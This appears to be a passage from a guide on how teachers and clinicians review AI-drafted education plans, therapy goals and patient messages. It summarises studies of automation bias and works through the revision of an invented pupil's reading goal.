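The reviewer can guard against this by underlining every statement about the pupil and writing its source next to it, such as a test, a dated observation or a conversation with a parent. If she cannot find a source, she checks whether the statement is true or deletes it. For example, a drafted behaviour plan might state that a boy shouts to get out of writing tasks, and propose breaks from writing. If staff have logged him shouting mostly at lunch, those breaks will not help him.

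Generating the plan again can't replace this check. The Georgetown testers repeated many prompts word for word and never got the same output twice. In one test they described a ten-year-old Jewish pupil with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). One of Playground's plans included a quiet space for prayer and permission to observe religious holidays. Another had no section on religious needs but included a monthly discussion group for exploring Jewish traditions. A detail that appears in only one version probably came from the generator, so a second run can help a reviewer find text to question, but a detail that appears in both may still be invented. A reviewer who decides to use the second version has to check all of it.

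The materials that come with a plan need the same check. In *Is there any room for ChatGPT AI bot in speech-language pathology?* (Birol, Berber Çiftci and colleagues, 2025), 15 speech and language therapists rated ChatGPT-4's work on a scale from one to three. For speech sound disorders, its clinical advice averaged 2.93 for accuracy, but its practice material averaged only 1.60. One exercise needed pairs of Turkish words that differ only in the sounds "p" and "b". ChatGPT paired "pati", which means paw, with "bati", which the researchers describe as non-existent. It also wrote sentences with words beginning with "ğ", although no Turkish word can begin with that letter. The researchers collected these outputs in July 2023, and current software may well make fewer such errors. A therapist who speaks the language can find the remaining ones by reading the material aloud before the session.

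After checking the facts, the reviewer confirms the starting level, which should include the task, date, conditions and result. "Reads below grade level" is too vague to measure progress from. An old figure can be worse because it looks precise. Suppose a draft gives a pupil's reading speed as 70 words a minute, copied from last spring's report, and sets a target of 85. If a new test in September gives 55, the pupil would have to gain 30 words a minute instead of 15, and the teacher would need to lower the target or provide much more help.

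### Needs the draft leaves out

To avoid omission errors, the reviewer can use the records and recent observations to list the person's four or five most important needs before opening the draft. She then checks whether the plan addresses each one. If a need isn't addressed, she adds a goal or notes why it can wait.

Software can also suggest needs that a teacher has overlooked. In Rakap and Balikci's trial with 30 teachers, the ChatGPT group wrote a larger share of its goals about communication, social skills, movement and the senses, and self-care. The other group focused more on behaviour and early academic skills. The wider range could be an improvement, but the counts do not show which children needed those goals. A self-care goal helps only a child who has trouble with self-care, so the teacher should check even a welcome suggestion against the child's record.

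A medical rehabilitation plan can look complete and still lack something essential. *Benchmarking large language models against human experts in rehabilitation medicine* (Cao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compared plans that five AI models wrote for 48 real cases with expert plans from Chinese medical textbooks. Six rehabilitation specialists scored the plans from one to five without knowing who or what had written them. The best model, Grok-4, averaged 4.31, and the textbook plans averaged 3.56. The models date from mid-2025, so newer ones may do better.

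A separate panel then studied 12 cases in which the textbook plan had scored higher than Grok-4's. For a heart transplant patient, Grok-4's plan was otherwise thorough but left out the precautions that protect a healing breastbone. Another patient had cancer, paralysis on one side of the body and severe emotional distress. The expert put treatment for mood and sleep first, reasoning that physical therapy could not work until the patient was calmer. Grok-4's plan also included detailed psychological care but listed it alongside the other therapies without giving it priority.

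The researchers selected these 12 cases because the model had done worse on them, so they do not show how often it makes such mistakes. They do suggest that a reviewer of a treatment plan should ask which precautions the condition requires and which problem will block progress on the others. The researchers also excluded cases that lacked important information, so all 48 cases had complete records. In an ordinary clinic, a draft may leave out a need because nobody has written it down, and a clinician who has met the patient may be the only one who knows about it.

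### A target that fits the person

Most of the generated plans used an 80% target, which critics say human-written plans also rely on too heavily. The right figure depends on the skill and the pupil. A girl who crosses the road safely in 80% of attempts is in danger one time in five, so her target should be much higher. For a boy who has never asked for help, asking a third of the times he needs it may be good progress for a year.

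Older plans are a poor standard for judging new drafts. *Teachers Are Using AI to Help Write IEPs. Advocates Have Concerns* (Blad, 2025) reports that the software many schools already used lets teachers pick prewritten goals from a menu. Olivia Coleman, who studies special education at the University of Central Florida, is reviewing 1,100 plans written before consumer chatbots arrived. She can often tell which plans came from the same teacher because the wording and objectives repeat.

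A reviewer can check whether a plan fits a pupil by covering the name and asking whether the plan would suit a classmate just as well. Two pupils may need the same goal, but then each pupil's record should include the reason.

The activities also have to suit the patient. In one of Cao and colleagues' cases, a man who ran a fruit shop needed to recover his memory and attention after a stroke. The expert's plan had him practise stocking, arranging and selling fruit, while Grok-4's plan used standard tasks such as recalling pictures. The panel also preferred a goal of putting on and taking off a cardigan without help to one of reaching 80 points on a disability scale. A patient can see why the cardigan goal matters and tell when he has met it.

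A plan could have left all this out and still scored well, because individualization counted for only 20% of the total. A plan that scored 5 on everything else and 1 on individualization would get 4.2 overall, far above the textbook average. The two specialists who rated the English versions also agreed less about individualization than about any other quality (0.27, where 1 is perfect agreement). Two raters are too few to prove much, but people who have never met a patient may well disagree about what suits that patient.

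The reviewer should also picture the plan in use. One of the Greek teachers said that ChatGPT's methods seemed designed for ideal conditions, and another pointed out that a good plan can fail if the child is upset. Even a sensible accommodation can become impossible to provide when many pupils are entitled to it. A colleague asked Waterfield how to seat a class of 30 in which 20 pupils had a right to preferential seating. A reviewer can often find such problems by asking who will carry out each part of the plan, and when.

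In psychotherapy, a reply can be kind and still be wrong for the patient. *Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists* (Lamm, Herbener and colleagues, 2026) compares AI and therapist replies in online cognitive behavioural therapy, in which patients work through exercises and exchange messages with a therapist. Fifty-four clinicians rated replies to five messages from invented patients, who had lasting physical symptoms that other diagnoses did not explain well. Each message had one reply by a therapist and one by an AI model, and the clinicians were not told which was which. The AI replies averaged 4.00 out of five for overall quality and 4.31 for empathy, compared with 3.96 and 4.08 for the therapists' replies.

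The written comments were less favourable. Clinicians described the AI replies as polished but generic, at times too empathetic and not challenging enough. If a patient writes that she stayed in bed all week because walking might make her pain worse, a warm reply that praises her for listening to her body may score high for empathy, but it also encourages her to keep avoiding walks, a habit her therapist may want to change. Before sending such a draft, the therapist should consider what the patient is likely to do after reading it.

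### Changing only sex, race or religion

The Georgetown testers gave MagicSchool two descriptions of an autistic pupil that differed only in the pupil's sex. The boy's plan mentioned strengths in technology and science and the girl's did not, although neither description named a favourite subject. Playground's plans had a similar problem in social science. A girl's plan prioritised the role of women in history, and a non-binary pupil's plan emphasised under-represented groups, including LGBTQ+ people. A boy's plan had no such goal.

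Searching for particular words would not reliably find such differences. Playground's software seemed to avoid the words "male" and "female", but its plans still differed by sex. Both generators also wrote more about weaknesses, relative to strengths, when the pupil had a mental health condition than a physical or neurological one. So imagining a different diagnosis is also worthwhile, at least for the sentences that describe the pupil's character.

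To apply this check, the reviewer rereads the draft and imagines that one characteristic has changed. If a sentence now seems odd, she looks for a reason for it in the record. Time off for a religious holiday is justified if the family observes it, but a monthly group for exploring Jewish traditions is not if neither the pupil nor the parents asked for one. Blad reports that Coleman and Waterfield's framework for using AI in education plans includes a checklist for finding bias in drafts.

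A school can also test the software itself by generating plans for invented pupils, but one pair of plans isn't enough. Suppose the software mentions science in half of all plans, whatever the pupil's sex. One boy's plan and one girl's plan would differ half the time by chance. If the school generated 20 plans for each sex, and science appeared in 14 of the boys' plans and 3 of the girls', the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance.

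The same caution applies to single examples from the Georgetown tests, since the testers got different plans even from identical prompts. That uncertainty matters more to a school deciding whether to buy the software than to a teacher reviewing one draft, because she should remove an unsupported stereotype whether or not the pupil's sex caused it.

### Measuring progress

A teacher has to be able to tell midway through the school year whether a plan is working. The draft should therefore state how often someone will check progress, and it should word the goal so that two adults watching the same lesson would record the same result. They might disagree about whether a boy "showed better self-control", but they could both count how often he asked for a break by holding up a card.

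Some plans describe what adults will do instead of what the pupil will learn. *Exploring the role of ChatGPT in special education* cites earlier research that found objectives of this kind. An objective such as "The teacher will provide three phonics lessons a week" describes a service, and the school could provide every lesson without the pupil learning anything.

The measure also has to suit the way the pupil communicates. Celeste has had to find ways to tell whether a child who does not speak knows the letters of the alphabet, and she asks ChatGPT for ideas. A reviewer might accept a task such as pointing to a letter or matching two cards. If the goal required the child to say the letters aloud, he would fail it even if he knew them all.

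Short tests can make a pupil appear to progress when he has not. Suppose a pupil can answer 60% of the questions on a certain kind of passage, and his target is 80%. If the teacher gives him five questions each week, he will get at least four right by luck about one week in three. Over 30 weeks he would reach the target about ten times without learning anything. With 20 questions in each test, he would reach it only about one time in 20. The teacher could use longer tests or require several good results in a row, and she should repeat the test some weeks later to see whether the skill has lasted.

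### Taking the draft to the family

Parents often know things that no school record contains. Suppose the software drafts a goal for a teenager to learn to order food in a café. His father might explain that the family never eats out, but his son badly wants to buy bread at the corner shop by himself. Buying bread takes almost the same skill, and the boy can practise it every morning.

The family needs a draft in language they can follow, a few days before the meeting. Specific questions work better than asking whether everything looks all right. A teacher might ask what the child already does at home that the plan treats as new, or which goal the parents would drop if they had to drop one. She can ask the pupil too. A child who does not speak might choose between pictures of two activities, or try the first step of a goal while the teacher watches how he reacts. In a clinic, the therapist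 can ask what the patient most wants to be able to do again.

People may hesitate to correct a document that looks finished. Foo Law Lab suggests that generators could produce bulleted outlines instead of prose, so a trained person has to consider and develop each suggestion. An outline might help parents for the same reason, especially if the teacher leaves space for them to add what they know about the child's interests and routines.

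Coleman and Waterfield recommend that teachers tell parents and pupils when they have used AI, show which content it wrote and record their edits. According to the review in NASET's journal, openness matters because a parent may stop trusting a teacher who cannot explain where a goal came from when asked. A teacher who has written a source next to every fact can answer easily.

Parents' reactions vary. In a survey that Blad describes, 64% of 336 parents whose children had such a plan or a disability accommodations plan thought it was a good idea for teachers to use AI to develop them. But the state of Georgia, in its guidance, tells educators not to use AI for high-stakes purposes such as education plans, and warns that a parent may see the result as disconnected from the child's needs. Teachers cannot tell in advance which view a family holds, so they have to ask.

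Stone reports that some parents now ask chatbots to put plans into plain language, prepare questions and propose goals. Kimberly Morris, a former preschool teacher, saw parents use AI to create home goals that matched the ones she had set at school. Using AI can help parents check a plan much better, because they arrive knowing what it means. It can also produce requests of 20 or 30 pages, which may take a teacher most of a day to read, according to Phyllis Wolfram of the Council of Administrators of Special Education. Wolfram suggests discussing how the recommendations differ from what the school already does, and why the parents think the difference is necessary.

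The teacher should check the facts in the parents' text as carefully as those in her own draft, since their chatbot can invent things too. Both the teacher and the parents should keep names, diagnoses and other identifying details out of tools that are not approved for such information.

### A reading goal from draft to final version

The following pupil is invented. Leila is ten and in fifth grade, and her teacher has asked a chatbot for a reading goal. The draft reads:

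> Leila reads at a fourth-grade level and has sensory needs. By next May, given a fifth-grade passage about friendship or family, she will answer comprehension questions with 80% accuracy on four of five weekly tests.

The teacher checks the facts first. She finds no mention of sensory needs in Leila's records, and nobody who works with Leila has noticed any, so she deletes the phrase. She also finds that "fourth-grade level" was last year's target, which Leila never reached.

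To find the real starting level, the teacher has Leila read three third-grade passages aloud. Her middle result is 62 correct words a minute, with 88% of the words correct. She answers five of ten questions about a third-grade passage she reads herself, and nine of ten about a fifth-grade passage the teacher reads to her. Leila understands stories and explanations well for her age but has trouble reading the words.

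Before opening the draft, the teacher had noted that Leila needs to read words accurately and keep up in science and history. The draft addresses neither need. The teacher decides to write a new goal for reading accuracy and to provide recordings of the class texts so that Leila can keep up while her reading improves.

The drafted target is unsuitable because weekly questions on fifth-grade passages would mostly show that Leila cannot read them. The teacher looks at Leila's past progress instead. Last year Leila gained 20 words a minute with one small-group lesson a week. This year she will have three lessons a week, and the teacher hopes for a gain of 28, which would bring her to 90. The teacher does not aim for 122 because three times as many lessons may not produce three times the gain.

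Next the teacher imagines the same draft for a boy and doubts that it would have specified passages about friendship or family. Leila mostly borrows books about volcanoes, so the teacher removes the restriction and looks for passages about science.

To measure progress, the teacher plans a short test every two weeks. Leila will read three new passages each time, and the teacher will record the middle result, because a single passage might be unusually easy or hard. If Leila improves steadily, she should reach about 76 words a minute halfway through the year.

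At home, Leila's mother reads the draft and mentions that Leila refuses to read aloud when her brothers are in the room. The teacher asks Leila about it. She hates reading in front of other people but doesn't mind reading to one adult. The teacher had planned to test her at a table with four other pupils, which would probably have made her results look worse than they were. The final version reads:

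> In September, Leila read third-grade passages aloud at 62 correct words a minute, with 88% accuracy. By next May, she will read new third-grade passages aloud, alone with her teacher, at 90 or more correct words a minute, with at least 95% accuracy. Her teacher will test her every two weeks with three passages and record the middle result.

This goal might lose a point or two for generality on the R-GORI scale because it covers one kind of passage and one listener. Leila can read to more people once she is ready. The target of 90 is still a judgement, which the January results will help to test. If she has reached only 64 by then, her teacher and parents should change the teaching without waiting for May. If she has reached 88, they should set a harder goal.

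## What reviewers catch and miss in controlled experiments

Leila's teacher found the mistakes in her draft because she had the records, the time and a sequence to follow. Researchers test how often reviewers manage this by giving people software outputs with known errors and counting how many get through, and the results are mostly discouraging.

Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients and could edit each one before "sending" it. Four drafts contained serious errors. One misspelled the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and the fourth treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

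PcMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 physicians missed, on average, two-thirds of the four faulty AI drafts they reviewed. Each error was missed by at least 13 of them, and only one physician corrected all four drafts. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft without any edits, but at least 65% missed each error. So for every faulty draft, at least a fifth of the physicians changed the text and left the error in. An edit in a real clinic's message logs is therefore weak evidence that someone checked the draft.

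The study had no group of physicians who answered the same messages without drafts, so it cannot show how many would have overlooked the blood clot anyway. The patients were also fictional, and physicians in a real clinic would have more reason to be careful but probably less time.

### Wrong statements

A wrong statement is easiest to catch when the reviewer can compare it with its source. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 crowdworkers check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports, with the relevant table from the report on the same screen. Reviewers caught 82% of figures with typos, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category. When spotting an error required applying the definitions shown at the bottom of every screen, they caught only 31%.

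These crowdworkers did far better with misspelled figures than the physicians did with a misspelled medicine. They knew exactly what to compare, whereas the physicians had to look for any kind of fault in a whole message. Errors were also more common among the figures, with four of the last seven wrong compared with four of the 18 drafts, and people probably look harder when they keep finding errors.

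Beck and colleagues also required half of the reviewers to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a figure. Those reviewers rejected fewer figures, both wrong and correct, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. Teachers may likewise reject fewer goals if their school lets them approve a goal with one click but makes them write a replacement for each one they reject. The study's bonus for the most accurate tenth of reviewers made no meaningful difference.

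A reviewer checking a diagnosis has no table to compare it with. Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o or conventional references. Half of the physicians got error-free recommendations, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

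Three physicians scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each answer came from. The group with error-free advice averaged 84.9% and the group with flawed advice 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Participants' leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. Both groups received sound advice on three of the six cases. If they reasoned equally well on those three, the 14-point difference across all six implies a difference of about 28 points on the other three.

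Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that any wrong information has this effect. The trial cannot rule this out, because every physician received advice from ChatGPT and none received the same errors from a colleague or textbook. A wrong diagnosis does the patient the same harm whatever its source, but the source matters to a clinic choosing a remedy. If a colleague's referral letter misleads physicians just as easily, warnings about AI will do little and the clinic needs better ways of checking any diagnosis. The trial also had no untrained group, so it shows that trained physicians remain vulnerable but not whether the training helped.

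A 2012 review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt pooled several studies and estimated that wrong advice from clinical software raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26%. This is a relative increase, so if clinicians working alone would make the wrong decision in 40 of 100 cases, they would do so in about 50 with the wrong advice.

In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists graded about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Even the most experienced group's accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. The radiologists never read the mammograms without suggestions, so the gap combines the benefit of right suggestions with the harm of wrong ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions that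 evidence of such harm comes from single or limited studies and does not establish how large or lasting the harm is.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals. Wrong recommendations made them significantly less accurate than they were without any. Correct recommendations raised their chance of an accurate decision tenfold. This figure presumably refers to odds, because a probability above 10% cannot increase tenfold.

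Experience seems to help with images, though the evidence is uneven. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) describes an experiment with 20 radiology residents and written breast-imaging cases. Residents at the higher training level had far lower odds of error (odds ratio 0.09). For heart sounds, Schlicker and colleagues found no such effect of experience.

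### Missing content

The draft about the child with ketoacidosis shows why missing content is hard to catch. Every sentence of general advice about stomach viruses can be correct, so a physician who checks each statement will find nothing wrong unless she notices that the child has a different illness. Although the message described textbook signs of ketoacidosis, only five of the 20 physicians addressed the omission.

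Fifteen physicians therefore missed this error. The overall average implies that about 13 missed each of the other three, including the misspelled medicine. These counts suggest that physicians don't reliably catch either omissions or wrong statements. With so few people, a difference of two is no evidence that omissions are harder to catch.

The drug-alert experiment by Lyell and colleagues provides firmer evidence about omissions, because students missed dangerous drugs much more often when the alert system failed to flag them than when they had no software. But a missing alert is simpler than an incomplete draft, because the students had one decision to make about each drug, whereas a reviewer of a long plan has to think of everything it should contain. A well-written draft may also make the reviewer feel that someone has already done this thinking.

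Experience may be less protective against omission errors, in which a person misses a problem that the system didn't flag. In a 1998 study of pilots by Mosier and colleagues, experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to make these errors. Someone who has watched a system work for years has some reason to assume that nothing is wrong when it raises no alert.

### Faults that appear only over many cases

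Software can also get worse gradually, for example after a hospital changes its recording equipment. No single output may then look especially odd, so a reviewer has to notice that errors have become more frequent.

Schlicker and colleagues simulated this in their experiment with heart sounds. Of their 48 participants, 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were resident physicians and 11 were more experienced. The researchers told them the software had been 96% accurate in validation. Each participant then classified 40 recordings in four blocks of ten. The software was right about nine recordings in the first block, six in the second, five in the third and none in the last. In the last block, the researchers also showed a picture of a different recording from the one playing, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

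By the last block, participants' accuracy had fallen from 81% to 58%, but only six of the 48 mentioned afterwards that the software had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed the decline. A user who realises that software is always wrong about a yes-or-no question can do the opposite and be right every time, but few participants did this.

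Half of the participants classified each recording before seeing the software's answer, so the researchers could measure unaided performance. Unaided performance did not decline significantly across the blocks, so harder recordings are unlikely to explain the fall. These participants' confidence in their first answers did decline, and sooner than their trust in the software did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the software's advertised accuracy led people to doubt themselves when they disagreed with it.

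The experiment compressed a malfunction into 40 recordings, and the software got steadily worse in the same order for every participant. A real fault might be even harder to notice if it came and went or affected only one patient in fifty. On the other hand, clinicians would usually have more information about the patient than a recording, an age group and a sex. The last block is also hard to interpret because the mismatched pictures may have confused participants as well as warning them.

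The participants also did not find out which of their answers were right. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), published in *PLOS Digital Health*, tested in two experiments whether seeing what happens to their patients helps reviewers detect a fault. Physicians treated 60 invented patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless because the drug worked equally well or equally badly in both groups.

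In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients given the drug recovered, compared with 20% of untreated patients. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100.

| Drug and measure | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Less sensitive" patients | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
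| Effective drug: share treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Effective drug: average rating | 70 | 51 | 50 |
| Useless drug: share treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Useless drug: average rating | 68 | 47 | 0 |

The physicians' own choices helped make the labels look right. With the effective drug, the treatment rates imply that about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients recovered, compared with about 14 of the 30 others. This was because fewer of the others got the drug. To recognize that the labels were wrong, a physician had to compare the treated patients alone, 70% of whom recovered in both groups. Similarly, if a clinic gives a boy fewer speech therapy sessions because software expects him to benefit little, his limited progress could seem to confirm the prediction.

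A physician had to withhold the drug and watch to learn that it did nothing. On average, physicians withheld it from only six or seven "highly sensitive" patients. They left about 19 of the other patients untreated, and about 13 of those recovered. Despite this reasonable amount of evidence, they rated the drug at 47 for the less sensitive group.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that following the labels may have been partly sensible. The physicians knew nothing about the disease or how the AI had been tested, and in ordinary practice they have good reason to follow established classifications. The experiment also had no group without labels. An earlier study by the same team, which did not attribute the labels to an AI, found a similar pattern among members of the public. This fits Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu's argument that wrong information misleads people whatever its source.

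### Unfair corrections

To isolate the effect of an error's source, researchers have to keep the error the same and change only who is said to have made it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) did this with 1,339 Greek teachers in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* Each teacher saw one pupil's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10. Some were told that a colleague had given the mark, others that an algorithm had. The mark was either too harsh, because the pupil had four of five answers right and deserved an 8, or too lenient, because the pupil had only one right and deserved a 2. A list on the screen showed which answers were right. The teachers then gave the mark they thought the pupil deserved.

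Goulas and colleagues measured how far each teacher's mark was from the fair one. The average distance was 1.39 points when a colleague had supposedly set the harsh mark. It was 0.30 points greater when an algorithm had supposedly set it, after adjustment for differences such as the teachers' age, experience and subject. The main result, 22%, is 0.30 as a share of 1.39. It does not mean that 22% of teachers accepted the harsh mark or that pupils lost 22% of their marks. The unadjusted averages were 1.39 and 1.59, a difference of about 14%.

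If nearly all the teachers gave 8 or less, a pupil who deserved an 8 would end up with about 6.6 after review of a colleague's mark and 6.3 after review of an algorithm's. The extra loss from the AI label, about 0.3 points, is modest compared with the 1.4 points lost under either label. That larger loss is surprising because the teachers could work out the fair mark by counting.

When the mark was too lenient, the label made no statistically significant difference. The average distance from the fair mark was 1.94 points with the human label and 1.82 with the AI label. The estimate of this difference is imprecise, so a moderate difference in either direction remains possible. On the evidence so far, reviewers help an undermarked pupil less when the mark came from software than when it came from a colleague. A pupil whose mark is too high keeps about as much of the benefit either way.

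The researchers attribute much of the effect to teachers' belief that the algorithm was competent, but their evidence for this is weaker because they measured these beliefs after the teachers had marked the work. They also report that teachers rated human graders' ability higher than the algorithm's even when the mark was harsh, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation. The effect was clearest among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology, but some differences between these groups and other teachers could be due to chance.

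Reviewers can also reject outputs that are right. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, the figure for BlackBerry was correct, but reviewers had to know how companies report emissions from electricity to recognise this. Only 21% judged it correctly. Reviewers who disliked AI tended to catch more errors than those who liked it, but they also rejected more correct figures. People may avoid software altogether after seeing it fail, even when it outperforms them, which researchers call algorithm aversion. A teacher who has seen a chatbot suggest one absurd goal may reject a good one later.

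None of these experiments tested whether reviewers correct errors equally well for different groups of users. A teacher might raise a low target for a talkative boy but leave the same target for a girl who does not speak, because the teacher is less sure what she can do. If the tendency to let harsh AI marks stand extends to low targets, it could most harm pupils whose abilities teachers are unsure of.

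### Weak and strong automation bias

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes weak automation bias, in which a reviewer follows wrong advice because she has not looked at the evidence, from strong automation bias, in which she has looked but trusts the software more. Suppose a draft written by the software gives a pupil's reading level as fourth grade, but the latest test in his file shows third grade. A teacher who approves the draft without opening the file shows weak automation bias, while one who sees the test and decides that the software must be right shows strong automation bias.

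Jovchevski and colleagues compare weak automation bias to negligence, but they find strong automation bias troubling because the professional has stopped exercising the judgement her job requires. Neither term applies if no contrary evidence was available. They also exclude errors caused by an unreasonable workload, so a manager who gives a caseworker 20 seconds per case cannot fairly blame automation bias for what the caseworker misses.

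Most experiments cannot separate the two. In an aviation study from 1992, an automated checklist advised pilots in a simulator to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three-quarters did, compared with a quarter of pilots using a traditional checklist. The instruments contradicted the advice, but the shutdowns alone do not show which pilots had read them. Biro and colleagues' results also do not show whether the physicians who sent the reply about a stomach bug had read the parent's message closely. The Greek teachers had the evidence on the same screen, which makes strong automation bias more plausible, though some may have skipped the list.

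The clearest sign of strong automation bias comes from the participants in Schlicker and colleagues' study who first listened to the recording and classified it themselves. When they then changed a right answer to a wrong one, they gave up a judgement they had already made.

Deferring to the software can be reasonable. Suppose a physician judges 75% of recordings correctly, believes the software judges 96% correctly, and makes her mistakes independently of it. If she is correct about the software, they will disagree in about 27 of 100 cases. The software will be right in 24 of these and the physician in three, so she should usually defer. But if the software's accuracy has fallen to 50%, they will disagree in 50 cases and she will be right in about 37 or 38 of them, so the same habit does harm. She cannot tell from a single disagreement which situation she is in. Current information about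 the software's error rate would help her more than an instruction to think for herself.

### Answering before seeing the software's answer

Cognitive forcing makes reviewers engage with a case, usually by having them record their own judgement before they see the software's. It should work well against weak automation bias, because reviewers have to look at the case, or at least guess, to record a judgement. It should work less well against strong automation bias, because reviewers can still defer to the software afterwards.

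The experiment with heart sounds tested this. Schlicker and colleagues randomly assigned 24 participants to see the software's answer before they heard each recording, and 24 to classify the recording first, then see the software's answer and change their own if they wished. The researchers expected those who answered first to cope better with the malfunction, but the two groups performed about equally well overall. In the last block, when the software was always wrong, those who answered first got 52% right and those who saw the software's answer first got 65%.

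The difference was little more than one recording in ten, and individual results varied so much that a gap this size in a single block could well be due to chance. It therefore does not show that answering first does harm, but the experiment does not support the expected benefit either. Participants who answered first were also no better at noticing the malfunction. When asked directly, eight of the 24 reported it, compared with ten of those who saw the software's answer first.

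Other experiments have shown people abandoning correct first answers. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights* (2021), 50 general practitioners assessed skin lesions before and after seeing what they believed was an AI's opinion. Correct opinions raised the share of correct diagnoses from 74% to 87% in everyday cases. Wrong opinions lowered the share of correct diagnoses by 24 percentage points and the share of correct treatment plans by 29. The doctors also became slightly more confident after the wrong advice, so their confidence would have been a poor guide for anyone checking their work.

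In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) used a similar sequence with 40 radiographers and 54 students. Participants judged X-rays of arms and hands, then saw a map of the areas that had influenced the software, and finally its verdict with a confidence percentage. The software was right about only 12 of the 21 examinations. Its feedback generally improved accuracy, but not when the software was wrong or when students judged images that showed an injury or disease. Participants' trust fell during the study.

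Everyone in these two studies answered first, so neither study can show whether answering first reduced the harm. The doctors might have made more mistakes if they had seen the wrong opinion at the start. The results do show that recording a first answer does not stop people from changing it for the worse.

Other evidence is more favourable. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 members of the public to choose healthier ingredients for meals, and compared several kinds of cognitive forcing with simply showing people the software's explanations. Cognitive forcing reduced reliance on wrong advice but did not eliminate it, and participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced reliance most. Nobody's health depended on these choices, and clinicians face other pressures, so the benefit may not carry over to a clinic.

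Liu and colleagues nevertheless recommend a teaching method in which trainee doctors explain their own diagnosis before they see the AI's. This is also meant to help them learn, because a trainee who always starts from the software's answer may never learn to reach one herself. Schlicker and colleagues likewise suggest that independent assessment could preserve diagnostic skills, though it takes more time.

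The evidence does not justify relying on this procedure alone for ordinary review. A clinic that uses it should decide in advance what happens when the two answers differ. For an important decision, a second clinician could judge the case without seeing either answer, which would at least prevent the first reviewer from settling every disagreement in the software's favour. The experiments described here did not test such a rule, so the clinic would need to check whether it works.

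### What remains untested for goals and plans

None of the experiments above asked reviewers to find errors in a therapy goal or an education plan. The studies of teachers using ChatGPT mostly measured how well the teachers wrote goals, which is a different skill from noticing that a polished goal is wrong. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (2026) is more relevant to vulnerable users because it compares clinicians' diagnoses of autism in children with and without AI support. But clinicians can diagnose autism without deciding what the child should learn next, which a goal must specify.

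The table gives an invented example of each kind of error in an education plan, with the nearest experimental evidence.

| Kind of error | Example in a plan | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong statement | Last year's reading level appears as this year's | Emissions figures, replies to patients, written diagnoses |
| Missing content | The plan has no goal for communication | Two replies that overlooked emergencies, and missing drug alerts |
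| Gradual malfunction | After an update, targets slowly become less ambitious | Heart sounds |
| Unfair correction | A teacher raises low targets for some pupils but not others | One exercise with a harsh or lenient mark |

The findings on wrong statements probably carry over best, because a teacher can compare a reading level with a test result much as a crowdworker compares a figure with a table. The findings on missing content, gradual malfunction and unfair corrections are much less certain to carry over. A teacher who reviews a dozen plans a year may never see enough to notice that the software's targets have become easier. She may also wait until May to learn whether a goal suited a child, whereas the physicians in Vinas and colleagues' study saw each result immediately and still drew the wrong conclusion.

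Tasks with one right answer suit experiments because researchers can count the mistakes. Setting goals for a pupil is seldom such a task. Two capable teachers may choose different targets, and some of the Greek teachers commented that they consider learning difficulties and family circumstances even when marking. But researchers could still test whether reviewers notice clear omissions. For example, they could give 200 teachers the file of a pupil who cannot ask for help. Half would write a plan from the file alone, and the other half would review a good draft with the communication goal removed. If 80 teachers in the first group included such a goal and only 50 in the second did, the draft would have led about 30 teachers to omit a goal they would otherwise have included.

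## Choosing, training and supporting reviewers

A reviewer needs to know her field, the person the output concerns and the errors the software tends to make. She also needs the original records, enough time and the authority to reject an output. Few people have all of this when a school or clinic first gives them the job. Training can supply some of it, but managers have to provide the time and authority.

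### Whom to choose

Some outputs make sense only to an expert. The EDPS gives the example of software that looks for disease in MRI scans, whose results a person without training in radiology cannot usefully check. Reviewers also need to know the patient or pupil. A speech therapist may see that a drafted feeding exercise is unsafe for a child who has trouble swallowing. The child's teacher may miss that, but she knows that he panics when anyone touches his face. If nobody knows both the field and the child, two people should share the review and record which part each has checked.

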